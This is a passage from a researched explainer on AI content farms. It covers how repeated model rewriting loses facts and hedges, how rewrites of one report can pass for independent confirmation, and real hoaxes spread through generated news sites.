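None of these studies took a random sample of content-farm articles, so there is no comparable error rate for the farms. Reported cases range from Prototype.Press, where 404 Media's reporter found no factual errors in the rewrites, to National Today, which published obvious nonsense. Journalists usually write about a farm because they noticed something absurd on it, so the published cases probably make farms look worse than they are on average.

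The 41% figure from newspapers could be too high or too low for content farms. A farm that rewrites a carefully reported article gives its model better material than a reporter who supplies a few notes, but newspapers have at least some editors. A farm that gives its model only a keyword and no search tool should do worse than both newspapers and farms that rewrite articles.

### Three false stories

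National Today attached the same false quotation to unrelated stories: "We must not let individuals continue to damage private property in San Francisco." Harrison Dupré found that the site had also given the name Jane Doe to the police chief of Burlington, Vermont, an official at the Securities and Exchange Commission and the governor of Iowa. If the quotation comes from the operator's standing instructions, the placeholder names may too, since a model that lacks the real details may copy names from a sample article. This is a guess, as TOP Agency did not answer Harrison Dupré's emails.

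Readers would probably notice a quotation about San Francisco in a story about the Dallas Cowboys. They would be less likely to question another that Harrison Dupré found, in which Pope Leo XIV supposedly said of an AI-generated picture of Trump as Jesus that Jesus "probably would not be on board with that". There is no evidence that he said it. Other quotations on the site are genuine. An article about the actress Lena Dunham took hers from interviews in the New York Times, Vanity Fair and the Guardian, without crediting any of them. Readers can't tell which quotations are genuine without searching for each one. After Harrison Dupré asked Google about the site, most of its pages disappeared from Google Search and Google News.

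The Coca-Cola story was probably a deliberate invention, not a mistake in rewriting. The earliest version that the fact-checking site Lead Stories (2025) found was posted on X on 3 October 2025. Briceño reports that another X post had added a figure of $100 million by 5 October. Coca-Cola had not sponsored the Super Bowl since 2018, and a spokesperson told Lead Stories that the story was "fabricated and completely false". NewsGuard gives only the month, October, for the News 24 article, so the farm may have copied the claim from social media.

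The same story also circulated about Elon Musk, who doesn't sponsor the Super Bowl either. Duke's *Elon Musk Did NOT Threaten To End His Super Bowl Sponsorship* (2025) traced that version to a network of clickbait websites and a Facebook page run from Vietnam, which had published many other false stories about Bad Bunny and the game. It isn't clear whether the same network started the Coca-Cola version. Once a story like this attracts clicks, an operator can make another just by changing the name, and a language model can write as many versions as the operator wants.

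According to NewsGuard, the only source for this account, CitizenWatchReport published a claim that two US senators spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine. Russian state media repeated it, and large social media accounts in the United States then picked it up. NewsGuard doesn't explain where the site got the figure, so either a model or the site's operator may have invented it. By the time the story reached Americans, anyone who looked for a source could find it reported as news by the state media of a country at war with Ukraine, as well as on an obscure website.

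## What happens to facts when summaries are summarised

Sites can easily pass on a single figure, like the $814,000 for the senators' hotels, but a whole article is harder to pass on intact, especially if each site has a language model rewrite the version it found. Each rewrite can lose or change something, and the next one starts from the altered version.

Psychologists have studied this since at least the 1930s with transmission chains, experiments in which each participant sees only the previous participant's version of a text and retells it to the next. The method resembles the game of telephone, but with every version recorded. Researchers now run the same experiments with language models.

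### A constant rate of loss

Suppose that each rewrite keeps a fixed share r of the facts it receives. After k rewrites, the share left is:

share left = r^k

If r is 0.95, 95% of the facts are left after one rewrite, 86% after three, 60% after ten and 8% after fifty.

The chance that every fact in an article survives falls much faster than the chance that a single fact does. If an article contains ten facts and each has a 95% chance of surviving a rewrite, independently of the others, the chance that all ten survive is 0.95^10, or about 60%. After three rewrites it is about 21%. A model can get almost every fact right in each rewrite, and after a few rewrites the article will still usually have something missing or wrong.

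The formula treats every fact alike, and it treats the fiftieth rewrite like the first. Experiments with long chains can test both assumptions.

### A hundred passes

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) wrote a 195-word news story about a city called Riverside that plans to spend $4.7 million renovating three public libraries. The city council approves the plan by six votes to three, a councilman predicts cost overruns, and a survey finds that 62% of residents support it. The researchers marked 26 details in the story, then gave it to Gemini 3.0 Flash with the instruction "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent". They gave the output and the same instruction to a new copy of the model, which had no memory of the earlier steps. They repeated this step 100 times, and ran the whole chain 100 times.

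On average, 8.8 of the 26 details survived (34%), and the text shrank to about 50 words. Most of the losses came in the first 20 passes. After that the number of details stayed close to nine.

No single value of r, the share of details kept in each pass, fits this result. Falling from 26 details to 8.8 in 100 passes requires an r of about 0.989, but that rate would leave 21 details (81%) at pass 20. Fitting the first 20 passes instead gives an r of about 0.947, which would leave almost nothing by pass 100.

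A better description is that about nine details are nearly permanent and the other 17 disappear quickly. The table compares this with the constant rate, using an assumed half-life of two passes for the 17, so that half of them are gone after two passes and three quarters after four.

| Pass | Constant rate | Nine lasting details, the rest with a half-life of two passes | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
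| 0 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 1 | 25.7 | 21.0 | |
| 3 | 25.2 | 14.9 | |
| 5 | 24.6 | 11.8 | |
| 10 | 23.3 | 9.3 | |
| 20 | 20.9 | 8.8 | about 9 |
| 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

The half-life of two passes is only an illustration, but it is in the range that Ghafouri and Ferrara measured for the most fragile details. Hedges, words such as "likely" that show uncertainty, had a half-life of one pass, as did claims made by people in the story. Quotations, percentages and durations had half-lives of up to three passes. Every chain still named Riverside at the end, and the sum of money and the quantities usually survived. Half of the chains still mentioned the City Council. About a third kept the result of the vote, and the dates survived about as often.

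### Why the losses stop

The plateau occurs partly because some details are more easily lost than others. The fragile ones disappear early, so the details left at pass 20 are, on average, much more likely to survive another summary than those at the start.

Repeated summarising also leaves less to cut. A model asked to share the important parts of a 195-word text will leave something out, but it can return a 50-word summary almost unchanged.

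Research on chains of human learners suggests a third reason. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) summarises the theory that when each learner sees only the previous learner's output, the chain drifts towards what the learners already expected and away from the evidence. A language model's short news summary typically includes a place, an institution and a sum of money. Once the text has that form, the next copy of the model is unlikely to alter it. The nine surviving details are therefore the ones Gemini tends to repeat, which may not be the most important ones.

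The final texts were missing two thirds of the original's details but were easy to mistake for faithful summaries. An automatic comparison with the original gave them a similarity of 0.78, where 1 means the same meaning. Software that checked only whether they were about the same subject as the original would probably pass them.

### How much is due to shortening

Anyone retelling the library story in 50 words would drop most of its 26 details. The final texts were about 26% of the original length and kept 34% of the details, so they had a little more detail per word than the story itself. Ghafouri and Ferrara did not ask the model to cut the story to 50 words in one step, so their results don't separate the loss caused by shortening from the loss caused by repetition.

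Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019), in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, separated the effect of repeated summarising from the effect of shortening. They took the abstracts of 16 papers from the New England Journal of Medicine. Crowd workers shortened each abstract from about 2,000 characters to 1,000, then other workers cut that version to 500, and so on down to 64. A comparison group shortened the original abstract directly to each length.

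Summaries that came out of a chain conveyed the study's conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often than other summaries of the same length, and they contradicted the original more often. One abstract reported that coffee drinkers were more likely to die, but that the relationship reversed once the researchers accounted for smoking and other factors. The final summary in one chain got this conclusion wrong.

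The chains also kept facts that were less relevant. In the shortest summaries, 29% of the fully intact facts in the chains were about the study's participants, compared with 14% in the summaries written directly from the abstract. Conclusions made up 4% of the intact facts in the chains and 13% in the direct summaries. A worker who has never seen the original can't easily tell which of the remaining facts mattered most.

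Intermediate summaries were sometimes useful. When a worker received the best of the eight summaries from the previous step, the new summary preserved most kinds of facts, though not the general conclusion, at least as well as one written directly from the abstract. This is presumably because a clear 500-character summary is easier to understand than a 2,000-character abstract full of jargon. A careful rewrite of a difficult report could therefore help the next writer, while a sloppy one makes later copies worse.

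Summaries that kept more of the original's key phrases lost fewer facts in the later steps. Content farms want their articles to share as few phrases as possible with the source, so their articles probably lose more facts when summarised repeatedly.

### Bad news and gossip

A model's biases can also affect which details survive. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) took stories from five earlier experiments with people and had ChatGPT summarise them three times in a row. Like the human participants, ChatGPT kept negative events better than positive ones, and social information better than facts about the weather or a missed lecture. From a list of statements about an invented running shoe, it kept the warning that the strap could cause sprained ankles and dropped the neutral or merely unpleasant points.

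ChatGPT also usually chose the more negative reading of ambiguous details. In one story, the main character sees a man take an old woman's bag, which could mean that he is helping her or robbing her. In a news report about a crime, presenting such an ambiguous act as a robbery would be a serious error.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield think the model learned these preferences from text written by people who share them. They tested only a January 2023 version of ChatGPT, with five chains per experiment and usually one story for each preference. They told the model to shorten the story and allowed it to omit information, so they could observe only what it left out.

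Gemini, by contrast, seems to tone down emotional language. Ghafouri and Ferrara sent social media posts through their chains and found that the most intense posts lost about three points on a seven-point intensity scale, while moderate ones lost around one. The two results are compatible, because a model can keep a frightening event and describe it calmly. If a content farm wants shocking headlines, however, the operator's instructions probably matter more than either tendency.

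### Hedges and certainty

A news story often depends on qualifiers such as "may", "reportedly" and "according to police". Ghafouri and Ferrara tested what happens to them using ten texts about artificial sweeteners, which gave the same facts with different degrees of confidence. The most cautious text called the link to weight "speculative", and the most extreme called weight loss a "biological certainty".

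On a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10, the texts started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 passes they were all close to 4.4. The cautious texts had become more assertive by up to 1.8 points, and the assertive ones less so by up to 2.6. The sweetener texts were only 55 to 60 words long at the start, so shortening probably doesn't explain much of this. A reader could hardly tell which texts had started tentative and which certain. News stories about a suspicion and a proven fact could likewise end up in the same tone.

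In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied single rewrites. They had five models rewrite 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports, then compared the certainty of each sentence before and after. Most of the models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. One model changed a radiologist's remark that a lung disease was a possible explanation into a statement that the patient had it.

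Asking for a news style, as content farms usually do, made changes in certainty more frequent. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of scientific findings 48% of the time when paraphrasing them and 75% of the time when rewriting them as if for the New York Times. The rate rose because the model replaced cautious verbs with stronger ones such as "discovered".

Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. But with the scientific findings, most of the change came in the first paraphrase.

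This one-sided drift may differ from the convergence that Ghafouri and Ferrara found because the two studies started with different kinds of sentences. Belem and colleagues deliberately chose half of their radiology sentences because they contained a hedge, and a cautious sentence can gain more certainty than it can lose. No sentence in their experiment called its claim a "mathematical fact". Careful news reports are more like the radiology sentences, so rewriting should usually make them sound more certain.

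The direction of the change is more certain than the exact percentages. Belem and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, to judge which of two sentences was more certain. They checked it against 129 people, who often disagreed with each other, and found that it matched the average judgement better than a typical individual did. People also exaggerate, and earlier research that Belem and colleagues cite found that about 30% of scientific findings were stated more strongly after passing through the media. Those researchers measured exaggeration differently, so the figure can't show whether models are better or worse than journalists.

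Summarising removes some hedges more readily than others. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), researchers summarised transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos about medicine. The summaries lost conversational expressions of doubt, while formal ones became relatively more prominent. In a local news story, a resident's "I think" may therefore disappear sooner than an official's "preliminary estimate".

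### Who said what

Opinions also lose their attribution. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote a text about data privacy with three views, each introduced as something some people believe. After 100 passes, an average of 0.91 of the three views remained. The texts read more like a textbook entry than a disagreement, with more words such as "framework" and "pillars", and numbered lists that the original did not have.

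The researchers counted a view as present only if a text contained at least two words from a list, so a good paraphrase in different words would count as a loss. But they also had a language model rate the texts, and its ratings moved in the same direction.

Whether an argument survives repeated summarising depends on the other arguments in the text. The researchers put four arguments about a policy into one text, two that people usually find persuasive and two that they don't. After 100 passes, the chains had kept 25% of the key phrases from the persuasive arguments and 14% from the others. When each argument had a text to itself, this advantage mostly disappeared. Arguments for and against the policy survived about equally, so the model showed no clear political preference. But if a newspaper quotes a mayor's obvious objection and a neighbour's unusual one, the neighbour's is more likely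 to disappear.

### What readers gained and lost

For each topic, Ghafouri and Ferrara showed about 200 people either the original texts or versions that had been through 100 passes. In a four-question test on the library story, readers of the original got 81% right and readers of the final version 42%. Most of the second group still knew the cost (78%) and the level of public support (88%). Only 2% knew how many jobs the project would create, and 1% knew which councilman had opposed it.

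That 88% is surprising, since percentages were among the first details to disappear in most chains. The readers probably saw only one of the 100 final texts, and the survey figure happened to survive in it. If so, the recall scores depend partly on which text the researchers picked.

Readers rated the final version of the library story as less informative than the original, at 2.9 out of 7 compared with 3.5. But they found the final versions of the sweetener texts more credible and convincing than the originals, and were more willing to share them. Trust in the cautious text, for example, rose from 3.6 to 4.3.

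The paper's abstract combines these results into a general warning that transmitted text seems more credible while telling readers less, but the two effects come from different texts. The sweetener originals were also unusual. A paragraph full of "perhaps theoretically possible" or "undeniably superior" sounds odd, so almost any rewrite would improve it. An ordinary news article might gain much less credibility. The loss was clearer for readers of the privacy text, who felt that they understood the issue less well and that the different views were presented less fairly.

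### When details are replaced

Counting the details that survive can miss errors in which a detail survives but its meaning changes. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate English texts into another language and back again, up to 100 times. One news item was about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a car worth £50,000. In the version after ten rounds through Thai, a bus had been fined $50,000. After 50 rounds, the bus had received $50,000 in compensation and there had been an explosion. By round 100, the bus had become a small car.

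The number 50,000 stayed the same in every summary, but what it referred to changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to a payment. A reader would have no reason to suspect the change, because each version is a plausible news item.

Ghafouri and Ferrara concluded that their chains lost information without replacing it, mainly because the texts became shorter. But they tracked only the 26 details they had marked in the original, so they would not have counted any false details added later.

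In Mohamed and colleagues' experiments, accuracy depended heavily on the intermediate language. They split each text into single claims and had another model check each claim against the original. With the news articles, accuracy fell four to five times as fast through Thai as through French, which is closer to English and which the models had probably seen much more of in training. When a chain went through French, Thai, Chinese and German in every round, accuracy also levelled off, but the original supported only about 5% of the claims after ten rounds, or 50 translations, and 4% after 100.

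They also tried repeatedly rephrasing articles in English, with an instruction to keep all of the meaning. Accuracy fell steadily and had not clearly levelled off after 100 rounds. Whether a stable core of facts survives therefore depends on the model and the task. These were small models from 2023 and 2024, with seven to nine billion parameters, and current models translate far better. The lorry story illustrates how errors build on each other, but it is a poor guide to how often they happen now.

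### Rewriting real articles

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to what content farms do. The researchers had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote every article repeatedly in different styles, such as one for teenagers and one strictly factual. After each rewrite, GPT-3.5 answered the questions from the new version, and GPT-4 marked the answers.

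The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. At a constant rate of loss, each rewrite would have kept at most 94% of what the previous one contained. Some wrong answers must have come from missing facts and others from changed ones, but the published description does not separate them. The articles date from 2018 to 2023, so GPT-3.5 may have remembered some answers from its training, which would make the true loss larger. On the other hand, GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and switching styles each time damages a text more than a plain rewrite does.

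Tests of more recent models suggest that the problem is smaller but still exists. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models documents such as ledgers, recipes and subtitles, and asked for changes that a second instruction could reverse. For example, a model might split a ledger into separate files by category and then merge them again, which would restore the original if it made no mistakes. The researchers measured how much of the document was still correct after up to 20 such edits.

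The table compares their results with what the constant rate predicts from the first two edits.

| Model | Correct after 2 edits | Predicted after 20 | Measured after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | under 1% | 14.7% |

The constant rate again overestimates the loss in long chains, but it is fairly accurate for short ones with the better models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it predicts 82% after 12 edits, and the measured figure was 84%. These models had to preserve everything, so their documents did not quickly shrink to a stable core as the library story did.

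Editing a ledger differs from rewriting news. The documents were much longer than the library story, the edits were more complicated, and the researchers added unrelated files as a distraction. Stronger models have also come out since. A single rewrite of a short article by a current model should lose less, provided the instruction asks the model to keep everything.

### Instructions and temperature

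An operator can reduce the losses with a better instruction. Mohamed and colleagues compared a bare translation request with a detailed one that told the model not to add, omit or change details. The detailed request preserved more facts. Belem and colleagues found that instructions also reduced changes in certainty, though some remained.

The operator can also change the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely word. Near zero, it almost always picks the most likely one. In Mohamed and colleagues' chains, accuracy kept falling at a temperature of 1, but near zero it dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed the same. This makes sense, because a model without randomness that returns a text unchanged once will do so every time.

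In one example, the original story said that UEFA, European football's governing body, had fined the English and Irish football associations after spectators booed the national anthems. At a temperature near zero, the chain kept this story through 100 rounds. At 0.75, the story described the anthems themselves as offensive, and at 1 it mentioned only unspecified "incidents".

A low temperature doesn't preserve hedges, however. Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most likely word made their models raise the certainty of sentences more often. The most likely wording of a finding may be a confident one. An operator who lowers the temperature could therefore get the names right more often and still publish suspicions as facts.

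A few words in the instruction can affect a text more than many repetitions. After 100 passes between copies of Gemini, 96% of the anxious posts in Ghafouri and Ferrara's study still read as anxious. The researchers then told the model to share the text with a human reader, and the figure fell to 27%, with most of the other posts becoming hopeful. The same change made almost no difference to the facts in the library story, since the model could not restore details missing from the text it was given.

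### The first few passes

Real chains are probably much shorter than 100 passes. National Today usually rewrote a newspaper's story once, and the obituary that mentioned the invented Brandon Hunter Foundation had apparently been through two programs. Farms rarely name their sources, so longer chains may exist. Experiments with people also use short chains. According to *From Storytelling to Facebook*, three steps are standard, and researchers consider them enough to reveal which content people prefer to pass on. Acerbi and Stubbersfield found that most of the changes in ChatGPT's stories came in the first step.

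The half-lives from the library story give a rough idea of what survives in such a chain. The table uses a constant rate of loss for each kind of detail, which is a reasonable assumption over only three passes.

| Kind of detail | Half-life in passes | Left after 1 pass | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges and claims | 1 | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| Quotations, percentages, durations | up to 3 | up to 79% | up to 63% | up to 50% |
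| Names of people, dates, votes | 7 to 57 | 91% to 99% | 82% to 98% | 74% to 96% |
| Places, sums of money, quantities | over 100 | over 99% | over 98% | over 97% |

After two rewrites, a reader would still learn where something happened and what it cost, but most of the expressions of doubt would be gone. The exact values apply to one model and one invented story, and they depend on the instruction, which was to include only the important parts. A farm that wants a full-length article would probably keep more quotations and percentages, although it may also draw on several sources at once.

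An instruction to write a longer article than the source can fill can also lead a model to invent details, an error that the library experiment was not designed to detect. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggested testing instructions that ask a model to elaborate on a text, but none of these chains used them. The invented people in the Taco Week article probably appeared in a single rewrite.

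## When generated articles become sources for new articles

In a transmission chain, each rewrite has a single source, the version before it. Real programs often work from several articles at once. *Michigan's newest newsrooms are AI machines built on others' reporting* (Howard, 2026) describes how Prism News uses AI to rewrite local reporting in northern Michigan. According to Spin Class' *The Tiny Israeli Start-Up Behind Hundreds of AI Pink Slime News Sites*, a Prism employee denied that the company copies articles and said its system gathers facts from "multiple independent sources" and writes a new article from them.

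Using several sources can make up for some of the losses in a single chain of summaries, because a quotation missing from one version may survive in another. But some of those sources may be generated. Recirculation, the use of published generated articles as sources, adds two problems. An error can keep spreading after the page it first appeared on is gone, because every new article that repeats it can serve as a source. Several rewrites of one report can also look like independent reports that agree.

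### Copies and confirmation

Journalists look for a second source because two people who found something out separately are unlikely to make the same mistake. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much a second source is worth:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a surprising claim about a mayor starts at odds of 1 to 20, a probability of just under 5%. A local news site that investigates would publish the claim 40% of the time if it were true and 10% if it were false. One report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the odds to 4 to 20, or about 17%.

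If five sites each investigate separately and all publish the claim, the ratios multiply:

1/20 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 51.2, or 98%

Now suppose that one site investigated and the other four had a program rewrite its article. The four would have published the claim whether it was true or false, because they only needed the first article to exist. Each has a likelihood ratio of 1:

1/20 × 4 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0.2, or 17%

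A site that does a little checking falls in between. If it drops 10% of true stories and 25% of false ones, its ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.75, or 1.2.

| Reports | All sites investigated | One investigated, the others rewrote it | One investigated, the others checked a little |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 44% | 17% | 19% |
| 3 | 76% | 17% | 22% |
| 5 | 98% | 17% | 29% |

A reader who mistakes four rewrites for independent reports would be 98% sure of a claim when they should be 17% sure. If a language model invented the claim, even the first report is almost no evidence for it, and the probability should stay near 5% however many sites repeat it.

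### Recognising a copy

Newspapers copied each other long before language models. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet. Of the 150 matching pairs they labelled, most were news agency stories, articles shared between papers with the same owner, or syndicated pieces. In 27 pairs, the articles were different and only standard text, such as a login page, matched.

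Software can find lightly edited copies of an article because the wording barely changes. When the researchers lightly edited 200 articles, as a local paper might edit an agency story, their program linked 92% of the edited versions to the originals. They then had three language models rewrite the same 200 articles, and the program linked none of the rewrites.

A different test compared the people and organisations named in the articles. An independent report usually names some that the earlier article did not, while a rewrite tends to keep the same ones. This test separated the models' rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly, but it identified only 17% of the real articles that shared a source.

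Invented details weaken the test for copied reports because they add new names. The researchers inserted false claims into real articles and asked phi4, a small language model, whether the claims were true. It accepted 57% to 67% of them when it saw every report. When the software showed it only one report from each group of suspected copies, it accepted 9% of the claims spread by plain copying, 14% of those spread by rewriting, and 34% when the rewrites contained invented details. A content farm that invents an expert therefore makes its article look more like independent reporting.

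Metales and colleagues also tested directly whether models treat copies of a report as confirmation. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, so that the models could rely only on the reports they were shown. The table gives the share of these claims that each model called true.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three differently worded reports | The same three, with a note that they are rewrites of one story |
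|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 34% | 57% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 36% |

A model that treated copies correctly would accept the same share of claims after three copies as after one report. The two Gemini models came closest, since the rise in each could be chance, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had little room to rise because it already accepted 93% of the claims after a single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim when the copies were worded differently, and content farms reword the articles they copy. The note helped Gemini 2.5 Pro a good deal, but articles on the web rarely come with one.

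The models were harder to mislead about things they already knew. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 31% of false claims about known facts when given three differently worded reports. Both small models accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. All four models are at least a year old.

Most of the models tested in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) strongly discounted exact repetition, but rewrites are harder to handle. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) reports that telling a model to discount copies can also make it give less weight to evidence that is not a copy.

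### Returning articles to their writers

Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, tested what happens to a false claim when language models keep receiving their own earlier articles. Liu chose twelve facts and wrote a false version of each that differed in one detail. For example, NASA held a briefing about Mars in Washington in 2015, and the false version placed it in Houston. Another put the guitarist Carlos Santana's birth a year late.

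Four models, Kimi-K2.6 and the Flash versions of GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4.1 and Qwen3.8, wrote about every fact for five rounds, with two articles per round. For each article, a model received twelve short texts and an instruction to write 180 to 230 words for a general audience. The instruction did not mention checking facts. Six of the texts gave the false version, two gave the true one and two supplied context.

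From the third round on, the last two texts differed between conditions. In the recirculation condition, they were the two articles the same model had written in the previous round. In the comparison condition, they were outside material, with three false texts for every true one. Each condition produced 96 articles in the final round.

| Final-round articles that… | Outside material | Own articles returned |
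|---|---|---|
| contained the complete false claim | 85 | 92 |
| contained it without rejecting it | 70 | 74 |
| endorsed it | 22 | 14 |
| explicitly rejected it | 15 | 18 |
| adopted the true version | 25 | 22 |

Recirculation made the false claims more common, even though fewer articles presented them as true. The models increasingly described a dispute over whether the briefing was in Houston or Washington.

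A cautious article like this still gives the next writer the event, the date and the wrong city. That writer may drop the doubt, and repeated summarising tends to remove doubts long before it removes place names. In Liu's five rounds the models mostly kept the doubt, but they also kept the false claim, which any later writer could state as fact. An article that gave only the correct city would not have passed on the error.

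One generated article contained the sentence "Most community posts place the event in Houston". This accurately described the texts the model received, since six gave Houston and two gave Washington, but the six were copies of a single text. A reader of the article could not have known that the majority came from repetition.

### Removing the false detail

Liu then tested whether editing old articles would stop the error. In articles from the second round, Liu changed "place the event in Houston" to "place it in one location" and left the rest of the text the same. GLM and DeepSeek wrote new articles from the edited and the unedited versions.

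The edits made almost no difference. The models repeated the false claim without rejecting it in 35 of 48 articles when they received the originals and in 36 of 48 when they received the edited versions. In a second run, the figure was 36 for both. The sentence about Houston reappeared word for word in an article written from an edited version, because the outside texts still named the city.

The test was weak, however, because the edits changed only 28 of the 60 old articles, counting those for three extra facts that Liu had used to develop the method. For 13 of the 30 combinations of fact and model, the writer received identical articles in both conditions, so any difference there could only be due to chance.

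Editing the old articles did help with one of the extra facts, a false quotation. In both runs, GLM repeated the quotation in both of its articles when the old ones contained it and in neither after the edit. DeepSeek did the same in the first run, but in the second it repeated the quotation with or without the edit. Correcting an old article can therefore sometimes stop the next writer from repeating an error, even when outside texts still contain it, but the edits made almost no difference across the twelve main facts.

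### How much the experiment can show

Recirculation could have added the false claims to at most 11 more articles, because 85 of the 96 articles contained them without it. DeepSeek repeated the false claim in all 24 of its articles, with or without recirculation.

The mix of sources was also unusual, because false texts outnumbered true ones three to one in every round, whereas a real event usually has many accurate reports. The ratio is more realistic for a hoax that only content farms cover. New copies of the false version kept arriving, so the experiment cannot show whether an error would survive on recirculated articles alone. It does show that an error can outlast individual articles, since the earliest ones had left the supply by the final round and the models wrote the claim into new ones.

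Kimi produced six of the seven additional articles with the complete false claim, and Qwen produced the other. Kimi's endorsements fell from eight to two, while DeepSeek's rose from three to six. Recirculation raised the number of articles that repeated the error without rejecting it for five facts, lowered it for two and left it unchanged for five. None of the models let the claim that Bill Clinton was the 43rd president stand, presumably because their training text so often describes him as the 42nd.

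Complete false claims rose by 7.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 13.5. Endorsement fell by 8.3 points, but this could be chance because the interval runs from a fall of 22.9 to a rise of 6.3. Endorsement was also lower when Liu combined the last three rounds, at 41 of 288 articles against 66.

The graders were two language models, GLM and Qwen, which had also written some of the articles. Liu checked samples by hand. Qwen counted fewer complete false claims than GLM but found the same pattern, with its count rising from 79 to 84 and endorsements falling from 19 to 9. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent people, because models can make the same mistakes, much as news sites do when they copy the same source. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) cites a test on a different task in which nine model judges gave only about as much information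 as two independent votes.

### Documented cases

The clearest real example of such a chain began in June 2010, when Legalienate, a site that publishes news, commentary and satire, ran a satirical article about the suicide of "Moshe Yatom", Benjamin Netanyahu's fictional psychiatrist. In November 2023 the AI-generated site Global Village Space published the story as news, apparently with the satire as its source, and thousands of social media users cited it, according to NewsGuard (2023).

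Iranian state television then covered the supposed suicide. NewsGuard's *AI-Generated Site Sparks Viral Hoax Claiming the Suicide of Netanyahu’s Purported Psychiatrist* describes the host telling viewers to read the rest on Global Village Space. A handful of other sites published obituaries of Yatom, and Global Village Space later relabelled its article as satire, according to AFP's *Proliferating 'news' sites spew AI-generated fake stories*. By then a reader could have found the story on a news site, on television and in several obituaries, all originating from one joke.

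Articles that repeat a false story can stay online after the original is deleted. On 25 June 2026 a site called The Editorial published the false story about 47 closed Alabama weeklies. One of the papers it listed, The Shelby County Reporter, was still publishing and won a state press award two days later. BirminghamWatch's *Another phony story. But (surprise!) some people still trust the media* (2026) reports that The Editorial removed the article within days, citing "fabricated specifics not supported by sources", and that the whole site later disappeared. The blog post that had relied on the article, *A right-wing media chain tried to replace 47 newspapers with AI*, stayed online with a correction added above the original text. A program that collected only the headline would miss the correction and pick up the false claim.

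In *I have a theory about AI fake news site The Editorial*, the blogger guesses that the site wanted links from trusted writers so that language models would trust its pro-China articles on Taiwan and Africa. There is no direct evidence for this motive, and the blogger admits the explanation may be different.

Large newsrooms have also cited generated articles. The New York Times' *The life, death and rebirth of an AI-generated news outlet* found that The Washington Post, Politico and The Guardian had linked to stories by BNN Breaking, which used AI to produce its news. Microsoft's MSN carried a misleading BNN story with a photograph of the Irish broadcaster Dave Fanning, who brought a defamation case. Microsoft ended its agreement with BNN. A reader who found a BNN claim through The Guardian would have had more reason to trust it, although a link alone does not mean the newspaper had checked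 it.

Sometimes one operation places articles in several outlets directly. Сизов (2026), in *Іранські фейки, що створені ШІ, ативно публікуються в американських інтернет-виданнях*, describes OpenAI's finding that users in Iran had placed about 100 AI-written articles in at least 20 news outlets. One invented columnist appeared in a small Florida weekly as well as on the much larger sites Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor. Readers who saw similar arguments about the war in Iran under different names could not tell that the articles came from the same people.

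After the Bondi Beach shooting in Sydney on 14 December 2025, a cautious answer helped an error persist. A bystander, Ahmed al-Ahmed, had disarmed one of the attackers. Atkinson (2025), in *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity*, traced the false name given to him, "Edward Crabtree", to an article on a website created on the day of the shooting. Information Age's *Grok lies about Bondi Beach shooting* reports that the site appeared to be AI-generated, and Indicator's *How the Crabtree conspiracy played out on X’s Community Notes* notes that its address imitated that of an established Australian news site.

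Grok, the chatbot on X, first named Crabtree as the hero. Startup Daily reports that it then said the man was either Crabtree or al-Ahmed, and finally called the Crabtree story fake. The second answer was more accurate than the first, but anyone who copied it would still have repeated the false name.

Reference works can spread errors because writers use them to check facts. Wikipedia has cited many sites on Next's list. It has also cited the Pravda network, a group of hundreds of pro-Kremlin sites, according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025). These citations show how propaganda reaches Wikipedia, but the cited pages may not have been machine-written, since the Pravda sites mainly republish material from elsewhere.

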